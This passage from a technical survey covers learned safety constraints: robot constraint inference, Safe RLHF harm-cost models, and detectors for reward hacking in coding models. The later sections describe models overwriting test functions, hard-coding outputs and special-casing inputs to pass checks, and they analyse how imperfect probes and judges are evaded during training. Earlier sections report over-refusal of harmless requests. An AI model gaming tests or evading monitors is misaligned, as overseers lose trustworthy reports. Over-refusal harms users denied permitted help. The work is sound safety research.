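| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones except on the quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that speeds up training, and without it, collisions on the quadrotor fell to 9.3%. A correct barrier function would guarantee safety, but the collisions show that a neural network approximating one does not.

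On the 2D robot's map, the classifier also flagged outlying areas that no expert had visited. Yang and Sibai describe how to extend the method to several tasks, but they did not test that version or try a learned filter on a new task.

### Generating violations with a learned model

Zhang and colleagues generate violations by predicting the results of small changes to the expert's actions, as described in the previous section. They also prove when such a prediction reveals a violation. The altered trajectory starts from a state the expert visited, changes the next few actions, and then continues in the best permitted way. If its total reward is higher than the expert's, at least one of the changed steps must break the rule. Otherwise the altered trajectory would be permitted and better than the expert's, contradicting the assumption that the expert is optimal.

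The proof assumes perfect predictions of movement and future reward, which Zhang and colleagues don't expect in practice. It also doesn't identify which step broke the rule. Their training raises the average cost over the whole altered segment, so it may also raise the cost of some permitted steps. They report that a large share of the states in the selected segments were forbidden.

In four simulated mazes, the new method's average overlap with the true forbidden region was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the earlier method for fixed recordings. Every method flagged the 15% of map positions it scored highest, so the result shows that the new method located the obstacles better, but not whether it would have chosen the right size for the forbidden region by itself.

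Zhang and colleagues then used each learned map to plan routes from 20 starting points per run. Depending on the maze, the robot spent 4% to 9% of its steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% with the earlier method. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% there because its controller cut across corners.

These tests varied the starting point within the training environments and did not include applying a constraint to a new task or robot. The generated violations also begin at demonstrated states and last only a few steps, so the classifier has to extrapolate if a new task takes the robot far from the demonstrations.

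## Harm classifiers as penalties in language model training

People can read a language model's answers and label the harmful ones, so a constraint classifier for text doesn't have to infer its rule from demonstrations. Two early systems used such labels to penalise harmful answers during reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) introduced Sparrow, a research chatbot with a classifier for rule violations. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate harm score and a Lagrange multiplier. Safe RLHF started from a 7-billion-parameter model far weaker than today's, so its figures don't indicate how often current models give harmful answers.

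### Learning from comparisons

Both systems build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model R then learns to predict their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(2 − 1), or about 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with high scores. A further penalty based on KL divergence keeps the model close to its starting point, which makes the reward model's mistakes harder to exploit.

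A single comparison has to cover everything people care about. If one answer explains how to commit a crime and the other refuses, the person choosing must weigh usefulness against harm, and people will weigh them differently.

### Sparrow's rule classifier

DeepMind wrote 23 rules for its chatbot Sparrow, such as not making threats, not making hateful comments and not claiming to be a person. Participants tried to trick the chatbot into breaking a rule, and DeepMind used their conversations to train a rule model, which estimates whether a reply breaks a given rule. It used other participants' choices between replies to train an ordinary preference model. The reward combined both models' scores, so it was higher if people were likely to prefer a reply and lower if the reply probably broke a rule. DeepMind then added new conversations with the trained chatbot to the data.

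Participants could still trick Sparrow into breaking a rule 8% of the time after training. According to Google DeepMind, the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. Sparrow also learned from preferences and could search the web for evidence, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule penalty.

### Two labels for each answer

In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime. The crowdworkers then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so a detailed answer to a criminal's question could be ranked as more helpful but also more harmful than the alternative.

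Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53% of comparisons, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%). A model that Dai and colleagues trained on the overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF.

### A cost model that ranks and classifies

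The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The safety labels and harmlessness rankings train a cost model C, whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. For a pair in which A is the more harmful answer, the loss that training minimises is:

−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A C(A)) − log σ(s_B C(B))

The label s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is small when A scores well above B, and the other two are small when each score has the correct sign. If A is harmful and scores 2, and B is harmless and scores −1, the loss is about 0.49. If B scored +1 instead, the ranking would still be correct, but the loss would rise to about 1.75 because B's score would have the wrong sign.

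Rankings alone would not set the zero point. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the differences unchanged, so no particular score would separate harmful from harmless answers, and a limit on average cost would be meaningless. Labels alone would not indicate which of two harmful answers is worse. When Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

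### What the changing multiplier does

Dai and colleagues first state the constraint for every answer, then relax it to an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer. With α as the limit on average cost, the policy maximises:

R(π) − λ(C(π) − α)

The relaxed constraint limits the average harm score, so a model can satisfy it while still giving some harmful answers. With a limit of 0, for example, three harmless answers that score −3 each offset one harmful answer that scores 9.

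After each update, the multiplier changes according to:

new λ = old λ × exp(η × old λ × (C(π) − α))

If λ is 1, η is 0.01 and the average cost is 5 above the limit, λ rises by about 5%. λ never reaches zero, unlike the multiplier in the plain update described earlier. The algorithm also divides the language model's update by 1 + λ, so that a large λ shifts the balance towards safety without making the update much larger.

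Harmless answers have negative costs, so subtracting the cost increases their reward. The constraint classifiers in earlier sections gave scores between 0 and 1, so subtracting them could never increase the reward. The table uses invented scores for three possible answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Cost | Penalised reward, λ = 5 | Penalised reward, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and harmful | 8 | 3 | −7 | 6.5 |
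| Useful and harmless | 6 | −2 | 16 | 7 |
| Refusal | 1 | −4 | 21 | 3 |

With λ fixed at 5, the policy learns to refuse, even though the useful answer is also harmless. A changing multiplier starts to fall once the average cost is below the limit, and at 0.5 the useful answer has the highest penalized reward. If λ fell to 0.1, the harmful answer would have the highest, so this multiplier can also overshoot.

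Dai and colleagues compared their method, Safe RLHF, with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced safety, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF.

### Three rounds of training

The starting model was Alpaca-7B. In each round, the newest policy answered a set of prompts, usually three to six times each, and crowdworkers labelled the answers. New reward and cost models were trained on these labels and then used to train the policy. Saunders and colleagues had proposed similar repeated labelling after their blocker failed in Road Runner, but they did not test it.

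Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the newest model and added prompts that had produced harmful answers. For example, the first-round model refused to judge officials by race when asked directly, but could do so when asked for a Python program. After the third round, the model refused that request too.

The table gives the main results by round. The last column describes how the policy's answers changed, as measured by reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds.

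| Round | Limit on average cost | Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | Change in the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95.62% | Much lower cost |
| 2 | −3 | 84.54% | Fewer harmful answers |
| 3 | −3 | 85.88% | More helpful, and most still harmless |

The drop in accuracy after the first round may be due to harder data. Once a policy stops giving openly harmful answers, the remaining failures are more subtle, such as a refusal that includes harmful details. But each round used a new cost model as well as new data, so the figures don't show how accurate the first cost model would have been on later answers.

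Crowdworkers, who judged independently of the cost model, labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round of training. In head-to-head comparisons judged by humans, the model's Elo scores rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model. When GPT-4 was the judge, the scores rose by 245 and 268 points.

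The evaluation prompts covered the same 14 categories as the labels, and some came from the same attacks as the training prompts, so the results give little evidence about new kinds of harm. Dai and colleagues also didn't train a policy against a cost model frozen after the first round, so they didn't measure the benefit of refitting it.

### Over-refusal as the cost of false alarms

When a cost model wrongly flags harmless answers, the policy may learn to refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Dai and colleagues measured helpfulness but did not test separately for over-refusal. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) later checked the Safe RLHF cost model for false alarms.

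The cost model classified only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF policy as safe. Human experts had confirmed at least 714 of them as safe, so the model must have flagged more than 600 safe answers. It seemed to react to words rather than meaning. One flagged answer advised a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. Another was a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

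The result was similar on XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. Human judges found that Safe RLHF handled 400 prompts correctly, either by helping with a harmless request or by refusing a harmful one. According to the cost model's scores, it handled only 32 correctly.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 84% or more that Dai and colleagues reported on their own data. The test prompts were different, and Pandit and colleagues were evaluating a competitor to their own method. If the cost model does score nearly every answer above zero, λ keeps rising because the limit can't be met, and helpfulness gets less and less weight.

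Pandit and colleagues partly blame the ranking term in the loss. They argue that ranking can push the worst of several harmless answers above zero, because six answers to a prompt give 15 comparisons but only six safety labels. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' safety labels in every comparison, for a total of 30 label terms. If a harmless answer scores at least zero and higher than another harmless answer, their comparison pushes its score up with a gradient of at most 0.5, while its label pushes the score down with a gradient of at least 0.5. Ranking alone should not cause this error under the published loss, so sensitivity to keywords seems the more likely explanation.

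Over-refusal can also occur when every label is correct. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) studies models fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with refusals. Those requests also contain harmless wording, and the model can learn to refuse whenever that wording appears. A more accurate classifier would not fix this, because the model learns the error from correctly labeled examples.

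### Rewarding help as well as penalising harm

A common way to stop the policy from collapsing into refusing everything is to include harmless prompts in training and reward useful answers to them. Kim and Kumar (2026) do this in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. On harmful prompts, they also use the same harm classifier to penalise harm in the final answer and to reward a limited amount of it in the preceding reasoning. The idea is that a model that has considered a request's harmful meaning can better tell whether the request is actually harmful.

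The reward for harmful reasoning stops growing at a score of 0.3. When Kim and Kumar combined the two scores into one reward for the whole output, the reasoning still became increasingly harmful. The effect spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. Training became stable once they rewarded each part of the output separately. Their final 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusals among open models of its size and type.

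*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) instead uses three rewards specific to harmless prompts. A verifier checks whether the reasoning identifies the prompt as harmless, whether the answer follows from that reasoning, and whether the answer is correct and useful.

Another approach is to grade the harm in the answer instead of deciding whether to refuse the prompt. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards indirect help, such as a safe alternative. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with this method, was safer than the earlier model o3 on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models differed in other ways, but controlled experiments also favoured the method over refusal training.

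### Constraints in natural language under domain shift

These cost models learn from labels for a fixed set of harms. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose learning constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour, then updating them when the situation changes. They intend the method for conversations but tested it on a grid of 25 squares, where sentences such as "You are in room (2, 3)" describe the agent's position. One square was dangerous at first, and a second became dangerous after 100 rounds of training.

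The classifier learned from routes that avoided the danger and routes that entered it. The policy's reward was 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.5 times the classifier's score at each step. Chua and colleagues compared this learned penalty with no constraint and with a correct constraint written by hand. They tested an agent that stores its values in a lookup table and one based on DistilBERT, a small language model. The results table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal safely and the average number of violations per attempt.

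| Agent and constraint | Success before | Violations before | Success after | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, learned | 0.205 | 0.833 | 0.231 | 1.523 |
| Simple, none | 0.161 | 1.757 | 0.189 | 2.588 |
| Simple, hand-written | 0.214 | 1.102 | 0.212 | 1.860 |
| DistilBERT, learned | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| DistilBERT, none | 0.296 | 1.341 | 0.289 | 2.177 |
| DistilBERT, hand-written | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0.036 |

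The learned constraint reduced the simple agent's violations before and after the change. The reduction after the change came from continued training on new examples that showed where the new danger was, not from generalisation. Even with the correct hand-written constraint, the simple agent committed 1.860 violations per attempt, so part of the problem was how the policy was trained.

The DistilBERT agent had a perfect safety record but usually failed to reach the goal. The reported spread across ten runs implies that two runs always reached it and eight never did. With the hand-written constraint, nine of the ten always did. An agent that avoids danger by failing at its task is like a chatbot that refuses every request. Although the grid was described in words, the learned constraint was a set of numerical scores, not a rule that a person could read.

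### Newer cost models and penalties

Pandit and colleagues replaced both parts of Safe RLHF. Their cost model learned only from safe and unsafe labels on 2,500 answers, many chosen to include alarming words in harmless contexts. In place of a changing multiplier, they used a fixed λ with a penalty that disappears once average cost meets the limit:

R(π) − λ × max(0, C(π) − α)

Unlike the fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tested, this formula gives no bonus for making harmless answers still safer. Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps the best policy's average cost close to the limit. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 10, a λ of 100 keeps that cost within 0.1 of the limit. They used a smaller λ in practice, so the proof does not apply to their trained model.

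Human judges compared the new model's answers with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the new model won 59.5% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, the new cost model classified 106 of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. This result favours the new model because it was trained against that cost model. The experiment changed both the classifier and the penalty, so the contribution of each is unclear.

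*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate reward and cost models but trains the policy against a stricter cost limit than the real one. The finished policy must then pass a statistical test that its average cost is within the real limit. In experiments on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability. The test allows for chance variation in the sample of answers, but a harmful answer that the cost model scores as harmless still counts as safe.

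Other work applies learned constraints without retraining the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) learns boundaries between safe and unsafe text in a model's internal representations and steers unsafe outputs back to the safe side. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) trains a separate set of boundaries for each category of harm, so researchers can adjust each set individually. These methods are closer to the action filters described earlier than to training penalties.

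Researchers also still reuse the original cost models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a cost model released with Safe RLHF to supply the penalty for training a different language model, with only 70 million parameters. The experiment tested whether a new optimisation algorithm converged, and the same cost model supplied the harm scores. It therefore shows that a cost model can be reused with a new policy, but not that people would judge the new policy less harmful after training.

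## How accurate a cheating detector must be

People disagree about which answers are harmful, so nobody can measure a harm classifier's errors exactly. Cheating on a programming task is easier to check, because software can run the submitted code against the real tests. Researchers can therefore build a detector that makes no mistakes, add errors at a known rate, and see how training changes. Wong, Engels and Nanda did this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), with ten training runs per setting. Their work extended experiments they first reported in December 2025, which used three runs per setting.

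### A programming task with a loophole

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. It wrote Python solutions to medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. An answer earned 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 points for correct formatting. Each prompt included the name of the function that would run the tests. If an answer defined a function with the same name, the new function replaced the original, so the model could supply its own tests. The prompt didn't mention this possibility.

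An answer counted as cheating if it passed the tests it supplied but failed the real ones. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. In every December run without a detector, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. The trained models cheated in about 79% of evaluation answers, and in another 14% they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never cheated.

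The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to the same problem, here 16. As Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe it, GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

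### Four detectors and two ways to use them

The ground-truth detector ran the real tests and made no mistakes. Flipping some of its labels at random produced detectors that were 90% or 70% accurate.

The third detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A probe can serve as a constraint classifier, and it is cheap to train because the language model itself needs no further training. For example, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on 500 answers, labeled for about $2.43 in total, and then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The December probe was trained on honest and cheating answers to problems outside the training set, and had an AUC of 0.99. The cheating answers came from models that had already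 learned to exploit loopholes, so some models had to learn to cheat before this probe could be trained.

The fourth detector was a judge, a separate language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) with instructions to reply 1 for cheating and 0 otherwise.

Wong and colleagues used each detector in two ways. The penalty subtracted 3 points from every flagged answer, so a cheating answer that the detector caught earned 0.5 points, the same as an honest failure. Screening left flagged answers out of the training update, so they had no advantage and didn't count towards the group's average.

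### Results from three runs per setting

With the ground-truth detector, a penalty reduced the average cheating rate to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, though it is unclear why.

Penalizing with the 90%-accurate detector did worse, with an average cheating rate of 15%, because one of the three runs failed. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, but using it as a penalty resulted in a cheating rate of 0%. When the probe screened answers instead, one run ended in cheating.

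The judge classified only about half of the answers correctly during training, although it detected about 85% to 95% of the cheating ones. Using it as a penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used it for screening ended in cheating. With either method, the models learned much less programming than they did with the probe or the ground truth.

Across all detectors, cheating exceeded 20% in one of 15 runs with a penalty and in four of 15 with screening. This is weak evidence that penalties are safer, because a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if both methods were equally likely to fail.

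The comparison between the probe and the 90%-accurate detector is even weaker because it depends on a single failed run. A setting that fails 30% of the time has a 34% chance of producing three successful runs in a row. Cost limited the number of runs. Wong reports in *Mitigating Reward Hacking through RL Training Interventions* that computing and judge calls cost $7,909 in total. An outside user reports on the same page that the code replicates, which supports the basic setting but not every comparison.

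### Why accuracy predicts programming skill better than cheating

Models trained with more accurate detectors solved more problems. The correlation was 0.75 with a penalty and 0.83 with screening. Detector accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with cheating.

One reason is that accuracy mostly measures false alarms when cheating is rare. Each run with the probe penalty produced about 51,000 answers, of which at most three were cheating. An accuracy of 80% therefore means the probe flagged about one honest answer in five, or roughly 10,000 per run. Recall, the share of cheating answers the detector catches, has almost no effect on this figure. In one of the 2026 runs, a probe with a low cut-off was only about 50% accurate, yet the model never cheated, so every flag was a false alarm.

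Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40% to 60%. A few cases of cheating that the detector missed early in training could decide which, so two runs with the same detector could end very differently.

Wong and colleagues ran each setting ten times and found that more accurate detectors led to fewer cheating runs, as long as the detectors' errors were random. The December experiments may have been too small to show this.

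### What a false alarm teaches the model

GRPO assigns a single advantage to each answer, so a penalty discourages every line of a flagged solution. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one of the four correct answers in the earlier example. The penalty lowers that answer's reward from 3.5 to 0.5 and its advantage from 1.73 to −0.48, so training makes a correct solution less likely.

False alarms also distort training on problems that the model can't yet solve. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they normally earn the same reward and have no effect on training. A single false alarm changes one reward to −2.5, which gives that answer an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others 0.26, so all that the model learns from that problem comes from the detector's mistake.

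Screening would drop a wrongly flagged answer, so the model would lose a useful example but wouldn't learn to avoid that answer. This may explain why, at the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that errors on individual answers lowered the model's score. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simpler programming problems and inverted some of the test results. Without errors, the model's best average score was 0.900 out of 1. Inverting all the results in 10% of groups lowered this to 0.891. Inverting the results for 10% of individual answers lowered it to 0.864, though this figure comes from only two runs. An inverted group pushes the model in the wrong direction,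 but most other groups still push it in the right one. Individual errors distort the comparisons within many groups, and a cheating detector typically makes errors of this kind.

### When the penalty is too small

In the failed run with the 90%-accurate penalty, a cheating answer earned 0.5 points if the detector caught it and 3.5 if it didn't. The average was:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure received a reward of only 0.5 unless it triggered a false alarm. In a group where every other answer failed honestly, a detected cheating answer was therefore at no disadvantage, while a single undetected one had an advantage of 3.87. A few cheating answers went undetected around step 50, and by about step 100 cheating made up roughly 20% of all answers.

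Raising the penalty to 4 points would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.1. This is only slightly below zero because the break-even penalty from the first section is 3/0.8, or 3.75 points. Each false alarm would also subtract more reward, so an honest failure would earn 0.1 on average instead of 0.2.

That calculation compares cheating with certain failure, but an honest attempt sometimes succeeds. Let p be the model's chance of solving a particular problem honestly. With a penalty of 3 points, the average rewards are:

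cheating: 3.5 − 3 × recall

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p − 3 × false-alarm rate

Cheating therefore earns more whenever:

p < 1 − (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the 2026 experiments, the model was solving about 35% of problems when cheating became common. With a 90%-accurate detector, an honest attempt then scored about 1.25 points on average, compared with 0.8 for cheating. But GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so cheating still scored higher on any problem the model solved less than 20% of the time.

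The table applies this condition to several detectors from the 2026 experiments. The judge was a larger language model, Qwen3 235B, and the probe learned from examples of deception unrelated to these programming problems. Their error rates come from tests run before training.

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | Cheating pays if the model solves fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 90% | 10% | 20% |
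| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 4% | 36% |
| Probe, high cut-off | 67% | 13% | 1% | 88% |
| Probe, medium cut-off | 76% | 51% | 10% | 59% |
| Probe, low cut-off | 70% | 88% | 40% | 52% |

The probe was most accurate at the medium cut-off, but the low cut-off removes the incentive to cheat on more problems. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing high recall even if it causes many false alarms. Judging by how false alarms affect learning, this is likely to reduce programming skill somewhat.

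Easier problems make cheating less likely because honest attempts succeed more often. Without a detector, all runs ended in cheating on the standard problems, where the model's initial success rate was 20%. On an easier set, where the initial rate was 49%, 60% of runs ended in cheating.

Halving the penalty left cheating unchecked, while larger penalties suppressed it more. However, when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed, with the models giving only incorrect answers. *HackTrace* (2026) describes GRPO training with a penalty from another cheating detector.

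### When screening removes too much

Screening reduces the number of answers the model learns from. Suppose the detector misses five cheating answers in a batch of 256, or 2%. If it removes 200 other answers, those five make up 9% of what remains. Correct answers are rare on hard problems, so the undetected cheating answers may also have the highest rewards. In one December run, the probe removed more than half of all answers, and cheating came to dominate the rest. This can happen within a few steps even if the detector classifies most answers correctly.

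In the 2026 experiments, cheating took hold in four of ten runs even though screening used the ground-truth detector and removed every answer that met the definition of cheating. The definition didn't cover answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem. These answers stayed in training with their full reward, so the model learned to replace the tests. It then also replaced them on problems it couldn't solve, and screening removed those answers without giving the model any negative feedback.

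In the December runs, attempts to replace the tests kept increasing under ground-truth screening, which was an early sign of this. But those runs lasted 200 steps instead of 400, and all three ended with little cheating. Even if the true failure rate were 40%, three runs would all succeed about 22% of the time.

A perfectly accurate detector can be inadequate for screening if its labels leave out behaviour that leads to cheating. Wong and colleagues later combined screening with a low cut-off, so that the detector would also remove many attempts to cheat.

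### Random errors and systematic ones

The detectors with flipped labels made random errors, so every type of cheating answer was equally likely to escape detection. A probe or judge makes systematic errors, and training can favour the answers it tends to miss.

Random errors in grading the task itself are relatively harmless. Rad and colleagues show in a simplified model of GRPO that such errors slow learning but don't reverse it, provided the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A cheating penalty must meet a stricter condition, because cheating already earns the full task reward, which the penalty must outweigh.

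Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of imperfect graders in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but when graders accepted wrong answers that a policy could learn to produce, progress sometimes stopped or performance collapsed. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), neither the overall error rate nor the difference between the rates at which a grader accepts correct and wrong answers reliably predicts which of these will happen.

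The 2026 results on cheating fit this pattern. The probe with a medium cut-off and the 70%-accurate random detector have almost the same break-even point in the table. Yet the random detectors prevented cheating and preserved programming skill at least as well as the probe and the judge, even when they were no more accurate. Most runs with the probe or judge penalty ended in cheating.

This seems to contradict the December result, in which the probe prevented cheating completely, but the two probes had different training data. The December probe was trained on cheating in this kind of programming task, while the 2026 probe was trained only on other kinds of deception. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs, it again suppressed cheating, including in seven runs with new random seeds. They tested it on a somewhat easier set of problems, which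 probably helped. Still, the results suggest that a probe works much better when its training data include the violation it has to detect.

### Accuracy before and during training

Two judges with nearly the same accuracy before training can produce very different policies. Qwen3 235B classified 85.7% of test answers correctly, and GLM 5.1, a more capable model, classified 85.2% correctly. The policy trained with Qwen3 235B's penalties solved 12.7% of problems, while the one trained with GLM 5.1's penalties solved 19.4%. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy as the policy changed.

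In the December experiments, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during runs that ended in cheating. In the other runs, it fell slightly or rose modestly. The fall suggests that training favoured answers the detector misclassified, but there were too few runs to establish this.

Part of the fall could also come from the changing mix of answers. Consider a detector with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. When no answers involve cheating, it is 95% accurate. When 60% of answers involve cheating, its accuracy is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 95%, or 80%. Its accuracy has fallen by 15 points, although it is no worse at recognising either kind of answer.

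Testing a detector on the same fixed set of answers before and after training rules out this explanation. Wong and colleagues did this for the probe from the run with no cheating and about 50% accuracy, and its recall fell from 89% to 48%.

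## Penalty strength and choice of labels in the HackTrace experiments

The labels that Wong and colleagues used for screening left out some of the behaviour that led to cheating. *HackTrace*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, examines another possible omission, failed attempts to cheat. A coding model might, for example, delete one failing test when another still fails. Labels that count only successful cheating would mark this attempt as honest. Jiang and colleagues compared detectors trained on such labels with detectors trained on labels that also count failed attempts. They then used a detector's score as a penalty, with weights from 0.5 to 10.

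### Attempts and successes

In the HackTrace experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote a program for a programming-contest problem, received the results of some visible tests, and could revise the program up to twice. In one version of the task, it could also edit the test file. In the other, the file was read-only, so the model could cheat only within the program, either by printing the expected outputs (hard-coding) or by adding branches for the visible inputs (special-casing). Each problem also had 12 hidden tests to check whether the program really worked.

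Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 trajectories. GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of them, and a rule marked the rest as honest because they had failed the visible tests without changing them. Each trajectory received two labels:

| Final files | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Attempt label | Success label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Pass | Fail | Positive | Positive |
| Shortcut | Fail | Any result | Positive | Negative |
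| Shortcut | Pass | Pass | Positive | Negative |
| No shortcut | Any result | Any result | Negative | Negative |

The two labels often differ. On the test problems with editable tests, the model took a shortcut in 2,478 trajectories but succeeded in only 333. Success can be even rarer when a task has strong protections. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long software projects, 13.8% of 1,300 runs contained at least one apparent attempt to cheat, but no run earned a reward that way. The coding agent in *FrogNano* (2026) attempted to cheat in about 3% of its trajectories and never succeeded. In either case, a detector trained on successes would have had no examples of cheating to learn from.

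On the problems with editable tests, four detectors that use the model's internal states had AUCs of 0.962 to 0.998 for shortcut attempts when they were trained on the attempt label. When they were trained on the success label, their AUCs for attempts were only 0.133 to 0.650, although they still detected successes well. An AUC of 0.133 means that the detector usually rated honest answers as more suspicious than shortcut attempts. These AUCs compare trajectories on the same problem, so recognising which problems are easy to cheat on doesn't raise a detector's AUC.

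A lack of examples could have caused this, because 97.6% of the successes in the training data came from the read-only version. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained new detectors only on the version with editable tests, with the same number of positive examples for each label. A detector that used the states computed during code generation had an AUC for attempts of 0.94 when trained on the attempt label and 0.44 when trained on the success label. The success-trained detector still separated successful cheating from honest passes, with an AUC of 0.85. Its errors were among trajectories that failed the visible tests, where its AUC was 0.47.

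The success label had marked failed shortcuts as negative examples, like honest failures, but removing them from the training data raised the AUC only from 0.47 to 0.55. The detector may also have learned signs that a program will pass, since every successful shortcut passes the visible tests and failed ones do not. A detector trained only to predict passing also ranked shortcuts below honest answers, with an AUC of 0.35, but Jiang and colleagues conclude that passing alone doesn't explain the result.

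The choice of label mattered less in the read-only version. Some detectors had an AUC of about 0.99 on failed shortcuts whichever label they were trained on, while others scored 0.05 to 0.15 lower when trained on the success label. The larger effect recurred on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, with editable tests. Detectors trained on success had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.70 for attempts, while those trained on attempts had AUCs of at least 0.84.

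The judge labeled attempts in two passes. The first covered only trajectories that had passed or changed the visible tests, and it skipped very short programs. A check of the excluded trajectories found many failed shortcuts, such as emptied test files with no program, and judging these groups in full in the second pass added 8,413 positive examples. A human reviewer, using a language model to help read the code, agreed with the final attempt label on 97% of 305 trajectories.

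Even with good labels, failed shortcuts can be hard to tell from honest failures. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) also counted attempts to manipulate a score as violations whether or not they succeeded, and compared them with honest failures whose visible score was too high. A small language model acting as judge separated the two with an AUC of 0.64, and a more capable one with an AUC of 0.80. Both figures are imprecise because the sample contained only 14 attempts.

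### How the detector uses the model's internal states

As Qwen3-8B writes each token, every one of its 36 layers computes a list of 4,096 numbers. The detector takes the lists from layers 18 and 24, rescales them and computes a weighted sum, which is the token's score. The main version, MultiMax, scores a trajectory by averaging its eight highest token scores. Training sets the weights so that trajectories with a shortcut get higher scores than honest ones.

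This adapts a method that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The method keeps only the highest-scoring tokens so that a long text doesn't dilute a brief signal. If eight of 600 tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average over all the tokens is 0.07, but the average of the top eight is 5. The attention version of the detector instead learns how much weight to give each token.

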